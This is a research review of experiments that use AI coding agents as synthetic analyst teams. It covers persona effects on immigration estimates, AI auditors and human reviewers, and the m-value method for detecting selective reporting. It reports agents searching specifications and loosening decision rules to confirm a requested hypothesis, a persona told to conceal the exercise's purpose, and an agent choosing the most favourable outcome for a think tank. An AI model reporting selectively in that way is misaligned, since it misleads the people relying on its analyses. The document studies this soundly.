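The choice of immigration measure shows how exploration can work. Models that used the stock of immigrants had much lower odds of a positive estimate (odds ratio 0.11), and models that used the flow had much higher odds (5.3). The pro-immigration agents used the stock less often than the anti-immigration agents did, and their odds of using the flow were 2.2 times as high. Across all the choices Miao and colleagues coded, the more a choice favoured positive results, the more the pro-immigration agents tended to use it (rank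 correlation 0.72).

The agents' written reasoning shows them applying different standards to the same evidence. Two agents with opposing personas each found small negative effects in simple regressions. The anti-immigration agent took them as a sign that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result, so it decided to add country and year fixed effects, which remove stable differences between countries and changes common to all of them. The concern was reasonable, and adding country fixed effects did not reliably produce the agent's preferred answer, since models that included them were somewhat less likely to give a positive estimate. The bias lay in when the agent looked for a problem. An analyst who questions only unwelcome results is more likely to stop at a welcome one, even if every correction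 is sound.

Miao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from a model's description whether its estimate would be positive. Given one model with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, it correctly picked the positive one 92 per cent of the time. That figure may be somewhat too high, because near-identical models from the same agent could appear in both the training and the test data. Still, it suggests that combinations of choices largely determine the sign of the estimate, even where, as in the human immigration study, the listed decisions taken separately explain little of the variance.

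### One belief, stated once

In June 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether giving the analyst a stated belief changes the results on the same immigration question, and found almost no effect. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each with the standard prompt and 20 times each with a prompt that began by describing the analyst as someone who believes immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favours tougher immigration laws. For both agents, the average estimate was −0.008 standard deviations without the belief and −0.007 with it.

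Human teams' estimates differed slightly more. Alizadeh and colleagues divided the teams into thirds by their attitude to immigration policy. The average estimate was −0.013 in the most anti-immigration third and −0.001 in the middle third. But only two of 24 teams in each group concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, so among human teams too, the difference in estimates did not lead to a difference in conclusions.

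The agents' verdicts moved slightly toward the assigned belief. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to five out of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four out of 20 for Codex. Alizadeh and colleagues treat these changes as noise, which they may be. Across both agents, support rose from 12.5 to 22.5 per cent, but with 40 runs in each condition the data are compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of about 26 percentage points. An effect as modest as the one Bertran and colleagues describe could easily go undetected.

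Alizadeh and colleagues also conclude that the belief reorganised the agents' methods. Claude Code included Italy, Austria and Portugal each 35 to 38 percentage points more often, and used ordinary least squares less. Codex added country and year fixed effects 28 points more often. But no change in an individual decision was statistically detectable, and the two agents' changes were unrelated. With more than 170 decisions and only 20 runs per condition, two batches of runs with the same prompt would differ considerably on some decisions, so the evidence that the belief changed the methods is weak. There is better evidence that the agents did not imitate biased human teams. Anti-immigration teams tended to favour the stock of immigrants as their measure and a narrower set of countries, and neither agent's choices clearly moved that way.

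### An instruction to find support

In a third set of runs, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, and Codex in five, up from three. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from about 19 to 26 per cent for Claude Code and from 23 to 25 per cent for Codex, but Alizadeh and colleagues could not distinguish these increases from chance. Claude Code's verdicts therefore changed mostly because it interpreted the estimates differently.

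They attribute this to missing decision rules. An example of such a rule, set before the analysis, is that the data support the hypothesis if at least four of six policy areas show a significant negative effect. Eleven of Claude Code's standard plans contained an explicit rule, compared with eight of those written under the new instruction. At least ten of the 12 runs without a rule supported the hypothesis.

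That explanation is incomplete. Eighteen runs supported the hypothesis and at most 12 of them lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule supported it. In the standard condition, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. Three of the confirmatory runs visibly loosened their criteria, for example by counting how many effects pointed in the predicted direction whether or not they were significant. Writing a rule therefore did not keep the verdict from shifting toward the answer the user wanted when the agent already knew that answer.

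### Why the experiments disagree about belief

The two immigration experiments used the same survey and similar agents, but they organised the work differently.

| | Ten-round experiment (July 2026) | Plan-first experiment (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6; Codex with GPT-5.4 as a check | Claude Code with Opus 4.7; Codex with GPT-5.5 |
| Comparison | Two opposing beliefs | One belief and no stated belief |
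| Mention of the belief | At the start and again in every round | At the start |
| Order of work | Ten rounds, each informed by earlier results | A written plan before any analysis, then execution |
| Estimates compared | One per agent, chosen from 100 | The average of all the agent's estimates |

The order of work probably explains much of the conflict between the two experiments. The agents in the plan-first experiment had to follow their written plans without tuning the results, so they had little chance to react to an unwelcome estimate. The closest equivalent in the work by Miao and colleagues is the first round, before the agents had seen any results, and the opposing groups hardly differed there either.

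Averaging all the estimates also hides selection. Suppose two agents fit the same 100 models, with an average effect of −0.002. If one reports a model with an effect of 0.015 and the other a model with −0.015, their reported results differ by 0.030, but their averages are identical. This cannot explain the growing gap between the rounds, since Miao and colleagues also calculated it from averages. Selection would have added to the gap only in their experiment.

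The wording probably also contributed. Miao and colleagues reminded the agents of their perspective at the start of every round, and the personas encouraged them to trust their own judgment about which findings were important. This goes a little further than giving them a belief. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once, in a prompt that also said an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have made the agents more likely to report a null result.

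Comparing one belief with none should also give a smaller difference than comparing two opposite beliefs. If the two personas in the ten-round experiment moved the estimates by equal amounts, each accounted for about 0.010. Support for welfare runs from 0 to 1 in these data, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and a shift of 0.010 is at least 0.02 standard deviations. Alizadeh and colleagues observed a shift of 0.001. The choice of comparison can therefore explain only part of the conflict, provided both experiments measured the effect of the same increase in immigration.

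The effect of the model is harder to judge, because the experiments had no model in common. Miao and colleagues found the gap with agents from two companies, so it is unlikely to be specific to Claude. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the models they used and may be less affected by an assigned belief. Researchers could test this by running one model with the same personas under both procedures and comparing both the chosen result and the average of all results.

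Bertran and colleagues found a modest effect of belief, which fits this account. Their agents could explore the data, but no one required them to fit 100 models or reminded them of a belief ten times. The fixed estimand is a less likely reason for the small effect, because the gap in the ten-round experiment remained when the estimand was fixed.

### Beliefs that nobody assigned

An agent without a persona may still have beliefs from its training. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) tested this in August with four newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Yang first asked each model to choose the more likely statement from pairs such as "alcohol causes throat cancer" and "COVID-19 vaccination causes throat cancer". The agents then analysed artificial datasets that had the same numbers and differed only in their labels.

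In the medical task, the agents analysed 20,000 invented health records in which an exposure was labelled alcohol, vaccination or X. The exposure truly raised the odds of cancer by 80 to 90 per cent, but an analyst who adjusted for medical visits and medication that came after the exposure would underestimate the effect or miss it. In the second task, the agents judged whether manipulation had shifted an election in the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country by more than half a percentage point. In the third, they judged whether an attack by China on Taiwan, by Turkey on Cyprus or by one unnamed state on another was more likely than not to succeed.

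Over 1,800 runs, the agents reached a positive conclusion most often when the label matched the models' existing beliefs, less often in the unnamed version, and least often when the label contradicted those beliefs. This order held in all three subjects, and the numerical estimates followed the same order.

Some of this may be reasonable. Suppose the data are three times as likely if an exposure causes cancer as if it doesn't. An analyst who gave alcohol an 80 per cent chance of being a cause should now give it 92 per cent, while one who gave vaccination a 5 per cent chance should now give it about 14 per cent. The two can interpret the data in the same way and still reach opposite conclusions. Yang therefore distinguishes this use of prior knowledge from motivated reasoning, in which the analyst searches for or judges evidence selectively to protect a belief. The agents' records also contained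 signs of motivated reasoning, as some agents ran more analyses or chose different specifications depending on the label, most clearly in the medical task.

An analyst may have good reasons to treat medical visits after a vaccination differently from visits after heavy drinking, so different specifications are not always a sign of bias. Yang addressed part of this problem with a second medical dataset in which the exposure had no effect and the same adjustment created a false one. In other versions, Yang made the estimand clearer and emphasised that the visits and medication came after the exposure, which reduced the influence of the labels but did not remove it.

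### What the organisers put into a synthetic team

These experiments show that the spread of a synthetic team's results depends partly on who writes the prompts. If a fraction *p* of the analysts receives one persona and the rest receive its opposite, and results within each group have the same standard deviation σ, the variance of the whole team is

σ² + *p*(1 − *p*)*g*²

where *g* is the gap between the two groups' averages. Take a gap of 0.020, as in the immigration experiment, and suppose that σ is 0.010. A team with a single persona then has a standard deviation of 0.010. If the organisers divide the analysts equally between two opposing personas, it rises to 0.014, and with one analyst in ten on the other side it is 0.012. The team's average moves too. If the two groups average −0.010 and +0.010, an equal division gives an average of zero, while a team with nine anti-immigration analysts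 for every pro-immigration one gives −0.008. The data are the same in every case.

Opposing personas can lead agents to defensible analyses that an agent without a persona would rarely try, and Miao and colleagues use them for this purpose. But organisers then need to justify the proportion of agents given each persona. To predict what human researchers would report, they need to know how common each belief is among those researchers. If they instead want to map the defensible options, they can deliberately include rare viewpoints, but the share of positive results then does not estimate the share that a typical group of experts would find.

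The workflow matters as much as the stated belief. An agent asked to produce 100 models and then choose one has more room to favour a belief than an agent that must write its plan in advance, and asking for supporting evidence can change the verdict even when the estimates hardly change. Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the exact prompts along with the code and data. Reporting results separately for each persona and model would also let readers see how much of the spread comes from the organisers' choices. The prompts would not reveal the beliefs that a model acquired in training, so organisers would have to measure those separately, as Yang did.

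## What AI and human reviewers accept

The organisers of a synthetic team also decide which runs to keep. Some runs contain plain mistakes, such as the yearly growth of 981 per cent in the futures experiment. These runs do not belong in a reference distribution, which is the range of results from many analyses that a supervisor can compare with one reported result. People cannot check thousands of runs by hand, so organisers have mostly used other models to check them.

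### An auditor that reads the whole run

Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their AI auditor and told it to act as a reviewer for a leading journal. The auditor reads the final report and the full record of the run, including code and output, so it can catch invented or recalled results like those in the pilot runs. If it cannot find the claimed results, it must give the run zero on every criterion.

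The prompt lists 12 criteria, each scored from 0 to 10. They include whether the analysis targets the right estimand, whether the standard errors suit the study's design, and whether the conclusion follows from the estimate and its uncertainty. The auditor also gives one of four overall verdicts, from "compliant" to "noncompliant".

Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed, or 67 per cent. The table shows the percentage that failed, by model and persona.

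| Persona | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 235B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3 Coder 480B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 8 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| Neutral | 5 | 19 | 29 | 29 |
| Convinced | 3 | 17 | 21 | 31 |
| Confirmation-seeking | 41 | 33 | 39 | 82 |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | 48 | 57 | 32 | 84 |
| All personas | 18 | 26 | 28 | 48 |

Across the four models, the auditor rejected 21 to 23 per cent of runs with each of the first three personas, but 53 and 57 per cent of runs with the two confirmation-seeking personas. In the rejected runs, the AI analysts more often searched through many specifications, overstated their conclusions or estimated the wrong quantity. Removing these runs narrowed the gap between personas most on the programming trial.

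Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the analysts, and its own runs failed the audit least often. Its analyses may have been the best, or its audits may have favoured analyses that resembled its own. It rejected nearly half of its own strongly confirmation-seeking runs, so it was not generally lenient towards its own work. A smaller bias could still have affected the ordinary runs, where it rejected 3 to 8 per cent of its own and 13 to 31 per cent of the other analysts'.

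The auditor also did not consistently catch a simple error, in which the analyst confused the direction of the hypothesis. This happened in fewer than 1 per cent of runs. For example, an analyst might find that programmers took 1.2 times as long with AI help and then report no support for the hypothesis that AI help makes tasks take longer. Bertran and colleagues corrected these errors with a fixed rule that compared the sign of each estimate with the predicted direction. Such a rule checks every run consistently, but only for errors that someone has anticipated.

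### Reviewers who see only the chosen analysis

Bertran and colleagues call the evaluation of AI auditors an open question. Miao and colleagues began to address it by giving some of the same analyses to a model and to people.

In Miao and colleagues' study, each AI analyst chose its main finding, and a second agent then looked for major errors and, where necessary, repaired the method for calculating uncertainty. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, then passed or failed the revised analysis. The analysts ran on a Claude model, and the researchers chose a reviewer from another company so that no model would grade its own work.

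The reviewer read a structured summary of the outcome, sample, control variables, statistical model and method for calculating uncertainty. The example summaries that Miao and colleagues publish contain no estimate, so a reviewer could not favour a welcome result. The reviewer was instructed to fail an analysis only for an error so serious that nobody should trust the estimate. A different but defensible choice did not count as an error.

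The AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses, or 86 per cent, and the rate hardly changed when Miao and colleagues repeated the review. It passed analyses from opposing personas at similar rates, so most of the contradictory findings survived. The 86 per cent is not comparable with the 67 per cent in the other experiment, where many agents were told to seek confirmation and no one repaired the analyses before the audit.

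For the human review, Miao and colleagues drew 40 of the analyses at random, ten for each of their four questions. Three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics judged each analysis without knowing that an AI agent had produced it or which persona the agent had. At least two of the three passed 31 of the 40 analyses (77.5 per cent). Individual reviewers passed 69 per cent on average.

### How far the reviewers agreed

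To measure agreement, Miao and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, which corrects for agreement by chance:

AC1 = (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*), with *C* = 2π(1 − π)

Here *P* is the share of analyses on which two reviewers agree, π is the average share they pass, and *C* is the agreement expected by chance. An AC1 of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The human reviewers' average AC1 was 0.30. With π at 0.69, *C* is 0.43, so two reviewers agreed on about 60 per cent of the analyses.

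Miao and colleagues preferred AC1 to Cohen's kappa, a more common measure, because kappa calculates chance agreement differently and can be misleading when nearly everything passes. Suppose two reviewers each pass 95 of 100 analyses and each fail five that the other passes. They agree on 90, but kappa is about −0.05, while AC1 is 0.89.

The human reviewers' agreement was low by either measure. Two reviewers who each passed 69 per cent of the analyses at random would agree on 57 per cent of them, only slightly fewer than the real reviewers did. The reported figures also imply that the three reviewers were unanimous on about 16 of the 40 analyses, compared with about 14 if all three had passed analyses at random at that rate.

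Part of the reason is probably that the reviewers had to decide for themselves how serious an error must be for them to reject an analysis. One of the published examples reduces the immigration survey to 55 data points, each an average for one country in one year, and then estimates a separate baseline for each of 32 countries. At least nine countries appear only once and so contribute nothing to the estimated effect of immigration. Competent reviewers might disagree about whether this is a cautious way to analyse country-level data or leaves too little information. The reviewers had only the summary, so they could not settle the question by looking at the code or the data.

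The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, an AC1 of 0.52, which Miao and colleagues describe as moderate. But a reviewer who passed every analysis would have agreed with the majority on 31 and had an AC1 of 0.72. The reported agreement is therefore poor evidence that the AI reviewer can identify the analyses that people would reject. If Miao and colleagues used the standard formula for AC1, their figures imply that the AI reviewer failed only four of the nine analyses that the human majority failed. However, the reviewers were so divided that the majority's verdicts on those nine are not a reliable standard.

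A better test uses papers with known errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured recall, the share of known errors that an AI verifier finds in policy research. Recall was about 30 per cent for the first reasoning models in early 2025. By February 2026 the best models found five out of six errors, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 per cent of errors in test cases with one error each. That model is newer than both reviewers described above, so a current auditor would probably catch more than they did. A verifier with high recall can still raise false alarms, which the paper assesses separately.

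These gains also limit what earlier studies can show about current models. For example, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that AI assistance gave human teams no measurable advantage in checking published research and was associated with finding fewer major errors.

### Models that rank models

Reviewers can also rank analyses instead of passing or failing them. Marginal Revolution quotes Grundl's description of a tournament in which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reviewed the analyses of DACA and full-time work. Each reviewer compared the same 300 groups of four submissions, one from a human team and one from each of the three AI agents. According to *When AI Beats Economists* (2026), a blog post by the assessment company RM Compare, the reviewers read the code and reports and followed a detailed template. All three gave the same average ranking: Codex with GPT-5.4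 first, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex second, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 third and the human teams last.

Simple self-preference cannot explain this order, because Opus placed its own submissions below those of both OpenAI agents and Gemini had no submissions in the tournament. But the reviewers could share a preference for features of model writing, such as thorough documentation and long lists of robustness checks. If they do, agreement among three of them is little stronger evidence than one reviewer's opinion. Grundl could test for this by asking human experts to rank the same groups without knowing who wrote what, or by adding known errors to some submissions and checking whether those submissions fall in the rankings.

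A ranking also does not show how many submissions are sound, since all four in a group may be flawed or all four acceptable. Still, the wider tails of the human estimates are consistent with the reviewers' verdict, because some extreme estimates were probably mistakes.

Evidence from complete papers is less favourable to AI. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in The Economist that an AI verifier run by Yanagizawa-Drott and Willner found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 AI-written policy papers. The Economist and the firm Refine then used several AI models and a human reviewer to check 100 papers that five top economics journals had accepted in 2026, and found a grave error in one in ten. The two checks used different tools and standards, so the rates are not directly comparable. Editors and referees had also selected the journal papers, unlike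 the human submissions in Grundl's tournament.

Tracing each disagreement to its cause is more informative than comparing error rates. The same report describes a project by Benjamin Kohler and colleagues where AI reproduced 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Discrepancies came from problems in the AI's work and in the original papers about equally often, and with better models a larger share came from the original papers.

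### A sound analysis can still be a selected one

Suppose one analyst plans a single regression, runs it and reports an effect of 0.015. Another fits 100 regressions, finds that the same one gives the largest effect, and reports only that. The two reports can be identical, so a reviewer who accepts the first must also accept the second. But the second is much weaker evidence, because the analyst would have reported any other regression that gave a larger effect.

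The reviewers in the experiment by Miao and colleagues saw a summary of only one of the 100 models each agent had fitted. They could judge whether that model was a reasonable way to answer the question, but not whether the agent had chosen it because of its result. Passing the review therefore doesn't show whether an agent reported selectively.

Bertran and colleagues' auditor could see much more, because trying many specifications leaves traces in the record. This mattered most for the strongly confirmation-seeking persona, in which the agent was instructed not to mention the purpose of the exercise in its report.

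Even a full record covers only one run. A user could launch 50 runs, each planning and carrying out one sensible analysis, and publish the most favourable. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, this would cost $84, and an auditor reading the published run's record would find no sign of a search. Shin (2026) likewise warns in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* that coding agents make such searches fast and cheap and give researchers more hidden choices. To detect this selection, a supervisor needs either a record of every run or a separate set of analyses for comparison.

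### How the filter shapes the reference distribution

Removing unsound runs also changes the composition of a synthetic team. If every persona in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues had started with the same number of runs, the two confirmation-seeking personas would have made up 40 per cent of the team before the audit and about 28 per cent after it. Among strongly confirmation-seeking runs, Qwen3 Coder's share would have fallen from 25 to about 9 per cent. Because models and personas differ in how often they support a hypothesis, the audit changes the team's overall results even if every rejection is justified.

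The criteria can also favour certain results. The auditor's prompt reserves the top score for robustness for "multiple thoughtful checks with consistent conclusions", so an analyst who reports that a reasonable alternative analysis reverses the finding may lose points. If the answer does depend on the choice of analysis, this could remove some of the runs that show it and make the remaining results look more settled than they are. Reviewers who never see the estimates avoid this bias, but they cannot check whether the conclusion follows from the estimates.

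The share of analyses that stay in the distribution also depends on how many reviewers must approve each one. The figures from the human review imply that requiring unanimous approval would keep about 14 of the 40 analyses (35 per cent), while requiring only one vote in favour would keep about 38 (95 per cent).

Miao and colleagues applied their AI review to every specification the agents had logged, including those from a neutral persona, rather than only to the agents' final selections. Of about 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed the review, and 71 per cent of these gave a negative estimate. If that share was different among the rejected specifications, the review changed the distribution of estimates. Publishing the results from before and after the review would show how much.

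A filter that accepted only error-free work would reject almost everything. The AI verifier found errors in all 1,000 AI-written papers, and human research would not do much better. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an AI workflow on the published data and code of 4,452 economics articles. For 3,460 of them (78 per cent), it flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendices, although a discrepancy need not affect the main finding. Organisers therefore have to decide how serious an error must be to exclude a run, and they should hold human analyses to the same standard. Otherwise, human results may look extreme beside the AI results only because their mistakes were not screened out.

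## Using the spread to judge one reported result

Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with the results of many other sound analyses of the same data to help detect selective reporting. Their measure is the m-value, short for "multiverse value", and they estimate it with a method called Agentic Bootstrap.

### How the m-value works

To make the comparison, researchers must declare a reference distribution, which means deciding which specifications count as sound and how likely an analyst is to choose each one. Miao and colleagues count a specification as sound if it passes an independent review for major errors. The probabilities matter as much as the list of sound specifications, because if 95 per cent of the distribution comes from specifications that measure immigration by the stock of immigrants, results based on the yearly flow may look unusual even though both measures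 are defensible.

Each specification turns the data into a single number, such as an estimated effect or a Z statistic. The m-value of a reported result *t* is

m = 2 × min(share of results at or below *t*, share of results at or above *t*)

Suppose 200 sound specifications estimate the effect of a tutoring scheme on test scores, and a report finds an effect of 9 points. Six specifications (a share of 0.03) give 9 points or more, and the other 194 (0.97) give less. The m-value is twice the smaller share, so m = 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. A report in the middle of the distribution would have an m-value close to 1. Doubling the share puts the m-value on the same scale as a two-sided p-value, which also allows for extreme results in either direction.

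A p-value is how often the same regression, run on new data, would give an estimate at least this far from zero if tutoring had no effect. An m-value is based on different analyses of the same data, so it measures how far the reported result is from what other analysts would find. Suppose nearly all 200 specifications give effects between 6 and 9 points, with standard errors of about 1.5. The reported effect of 9 points then has a p-value far below 0.001 and an m-value of 0.06. A reported effect of zero would have a p-value of 1 and an m-value of 0, because none of the 200 analyses gave an estimate near zero.

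Miao and colleagues read the two numbers together. They call a significant result with a large m-value a "robust signal" and a significant result with a small one "analysis-fragile". The distinction rests on a standard way of dividing the variance of an estimate:

total variance = average sampling variance within a specification + variance between the specifications' expected estimates

Standard errors and p-values account for sampling error, and Miao and colleagues intend the m-value to account for the choice of specification, but a single dataset does not separate the two cleanly. If one analyst uses the 1996 survey and another uses the 2006 survey, their estimates will differ partly by chance because the surveys had different respondents, even if the true effect was the same in both years. Some of the spread across specifications is therefore sampling error.

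### What the theorems require

Miao and colleagues prove that the m-value is calibrated, meaning that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if the report is a random draw from the declared distribution and the results vary continuously. If 100 analysts each drew a specification at random and reported the result, about five would have m-values below 0.05. One small m-value is therefore weak evidence of selection, but a large collection of reports with far more than 5 per cent of m-values below 0.05 is very unlikely to have come from random draws.

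They also prove that a sample of specifications is enough to estimate the relevant share. If *K* specifications are independent draws from the declared distribution, the share *s* that falls in a given tail is correct on average, with a standard error of

√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*K*)

In the tutoring example, *s* is 0.03 and *K* is 200, so the standard error is 0.012 for the share and 0.024 for the m-value. The estimate of 0.06 is compatible with a true m-value from about 0.01 to 0.11. Taking the smaller of the two observed shares also lowers the estimate slightly for reports near the middle, but has little effect in the tails.

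Both proofs take the declared distribution as given. A mathematical proof cannot show whether that distribution includes the right analyses in sensible proportions.

### Agentic Bootstrap and 897 human specifications

The ordinary bootstrap estimates sampling error by redrawing observations from a dataset many times. Agentic Bootstrap redraws analyses instead. For the immigration question, a language model wrote three personas, two opposing and one neutral, and Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents with each. They gave equal weight in the reference distribution to each of the 4,392 specifications that passed the methodological review.

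They then placed human results in this distribution. The 897 human specifications came only from the 42 teams with a clear prior belief in the many-analysts study by Breznau and colleagues. The anti-immigration teams contributed 516 specifications and the pro-immigration teams 381.

The middle 95 per cent of the agents' Z statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so a human result outside that interval had an m-value below 0.05. The corresponding interval for effect sizes was 0.040 wide, compared with an average of 0.014 for the 95 per cent confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis mattered considerably more than sampling error on this question.

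The interval is lopsided because most of the agents' estimates were negative. A result with Z = 3 falls outside it and one with Z = −3 falls inside, although both have a p-value of about 0.003. The label "robust signal" can therefore be misleading. A result with Z = 2.5 would get the label because it is significant and lies inside the interval, even though 71 per cent of the agents' specifications gave an effect in the opposite direction.

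The table compares the human results with the shares expected from random draws.

| | Human specifications | Agents' specifications |
|---|---|---|
| m below 0.05 | 13.5% | 5% |
| m below 0.01 | 1.8% | 1% |
| m below 0.05, among significant results only | 40% | 16.7% |

About 121 of the 897 human specifications had an m-value below 0.05, compared with about 45 expected from random draws. Miao and colleagues describe the excess among significant results as "consistent with substantial selective reporting".

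The comparison among significant results (40 per cent for humans, 16.7 per cent for agents) adds little to the overall one (13.5 and 5 per cent). The interval from −5.3 to 2.9 extends past the usual thresholds of ±1.96 on both sides, so every result with an m-value below 0.05 is also significant. The figures in the table imply that about 34 per cent of the human specifications were significant (13.5/40), compared with about 30 per cent of the agents' (5/16.7), so looking only at significant results roughly triples both percentages.

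### Other explanations for the unusual results

Selective reporting would produce an excess of small m-values, but so would any other difference between the human specifications and the agents'. About 20 per cent of the human specifications used a type of statistical model absent from the agents' set, but these alone probably do not explain the excess. Overall, 13.5 per cent of the human specifications had m-values below 0.05. If the other 80 per cent had behaved like random draws, they would have contributed 4 of those 13.5 percentage points, and nearly half of the 20 per cent would have needed m-values below 0.05 to supply the rest. Miao and colleagues could test this by calculating the excess separately for the two groups.

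However, the 80 per cent overlap covers only the type of model. Two multilevel models can still differ in their countries, years, outcomes and control variables. Alizadeh and colleagues, who compared agents with human teams on the same survey, found that no agent model matched a human model on every coded decision. Human teams could therefore have worked in parts of the multiverse that the agents rarely sampled, without choosing any analysis for its result.

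The instructions may have limited the agents' range. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, point out that Miao and colleagues gave the agents seven preset kinds of choice to vary, such as the outcome, the sample and the controls, and warn that a fixed list can miss genuine choices and so understate the uncertainty. A distribution that is too narrow gives too many human results a small m-value. But Miao and colleagues also told the agents to vary their choices systematically, so the agents may have produced rare combinations more often than human analysts would. That would widen the distribution and make unusual human results look typical.

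Mistakes could also be a cause, because Miao and colleagues reviewed the agents' specifications but not the human ones. If errors pushed about 9 per cent of the human specifications outside the interval, and the rest were ordinary draws, the total outside it would reach 13.5 per cent without any selection. That error rate is plausible, because individual human reviewers rejected 31 per cent of the agents' analyses on average, though most errors would not produce extreme results.

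One of the published examples looks more like a mistake or an odd measure than a clever choice. An anti-immigration team reported an effect of −0.35 with Z = −12.2, which gave an m-value of 0.03. If the estimate is on the same scale as the others, support for welfare falls by 35 percentage points for every additional percentage point of immigrants, so a rise of three points would eliminate all support.

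In the same example, an m-value of 0.03 means that about 1.5 per cent of the agents' specifications, some 66 in all, had Z statistics of −12.2 or lower. Values this extreme are suspicious in data with only 46 countries and about 107 combinations of country and survey year. Some of these specifications probably treated tens of thousands of respondents as independent evidence about immigration, even though everyone in a country and year shares the same immigration figure. If so, errors that the review did not remove also widened the reference distribution.

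Miao and colleagues also left out human teams with middling beliefs but used a neutral persona in a third of the agent runs. If strong beliefs lead to more extreme results, a larger share of the human results than of the agent results would be extreme, even if each team reported everything it tried.

If beliefs drove selective reporting, the anti-immigration teams' unusual results should also be mostly negative and the pro-immigration teams' mostly positive. The 13.5 per cent figure cannot show this pattern because the two-sided m-value ignores the sign. However, the average Z statistics of the two human groups differed by only 0.6, a small difference compared with an interval 8.2 wide. This makes it less likely that the teams' beliefs determined the direction of most of the unusual results.

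The setting of the human study is another reason for caution, because an excess of unusual results is much weaker evidence of selection there than in a set of published headline findings. Breznau and colleagues describe their participants as "freed from pressures to distort results", since they did not need a significant finding to satisfy a journal. The teams also submitted about 21 specifications each on average, rather than one favoured result. Selection remains possible, because a team could have dropped models it disliked before submitting the rest.

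### How many independent analyses there are

Each agent produced its roughly 100 specifications in sequence and could see the earlier results, so its specifications resemble one another. An agent that settles on one group of countries in its second round may use it in dozens of later models. The formula for the standard error assumes independent draws, and the table shows how much the standard error depends on which unit one treats as independent.

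| Independent units | Standard error of a 2.5% tail share | Standard error of an m-value of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,392 specifications | 0.24 points | 0.5 points |
| 60 runs | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |

The smaller standard error would be right if specifications from the same run were no more alike than those from different runs, and the larger one would be right if each run in effect contributed a single analysis. The true error lies between the two. For instance, if landing in the tail had a correlation of 0.1 between specifications from the same run, the 4,392 specifications would carry about as much information as 530 independent ones, and the standard error of the tail share would be about 0.7 percentage points.

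Miao and colleagues acknowledge the clustering and calculate uncertainty intervals for m-values by resampling whole runs, but they do not account for the clustering in every interval. They report that significant human results were 2.4 times as likely as significant agent results to have an m-value below 0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Treating every specification, human or agent, as independent gives the same interval.

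The human specifications are also clustered, by team. Engzell notes that much of the variation in the human study is within teams, but models from the same team still tend to share data preparation and a general approach. If all the models from just four average-sized teams had fallen outside the interval, and the other teams' models had been ordinary draws, about 14 per cent of the human specifications would have had m-values below 0.05. Miao and colleagues tested whether the human m-values were uniformly distributed and obtained p-values below one in a billion. Treating the 42 teams, instead of the 897 specifications, as the independent observations would give much larger p-values.

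### The check with a second agent

Miao and colleagues rebuilt the reference distribution with Codex, running GPT-5.4, to see whether the results depended on the agent. The human m-values from the two distributions had a rank correlation of 0.93, and for 93 per cent of the specifications, m was on the same side of 0.05 in both.

A high rank correlation cannot show that the reference distribution has the right width, which the claim of selective reporting depends on. Both versions start from the same human Z statistics and give smaller m-values to results further from the middle. Suppose two symmetric reference distributions of Z statistics are centred on −1, but one is twice as wide as the other. They rank every report identically, yet the narrower one gives many more reports an m-value below 0.05.

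Agreement on individual classifications is more informative. The two agents disagreed on 7 per cent of them, or about 63 specifications, compared with the 121 that had an m-value below 0.05 in the original version. The overall excess may well remain with a different agent, but the classification of a particular report near the threshold may often change. The two agents also used the same kinds of persona and the same seven preset choices, so they could overlook the same problems.

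### Selected results with ordinary m-values

The persona experiments offer the opposite test, because the logs show that those agents selected results to suit their beliefs. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) read the agents' final Z statistics from a chart in the m-value paper. The average was −2.3 for the anti-immigration agents and +1.9 for the pro-immigration agents, a gap of 4.2, although the paper's text gives it as 5.7. Both averages lie well inside the interval from −5.3 to 2.9, so a typical selected report would not have a small m-value. Agents with the same two personas had produced two-thirds of the runs in the reference distribution, which helps explain why their choices looked ordinary.

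Gunsilius and colleagues then found a clear case of the same problem with a newer model, GPT-6-Luna. They gave it the immigration data and a request from a fictional pro-immigration think tank for the "most compelling finding". The agent ran the same regression for six welfare outcomes and chose support for the unemployed because that outcome had the clearest negative estimate. Support was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale in countries where the immigrant share was 10 percentage points higher (p = 0.0123).

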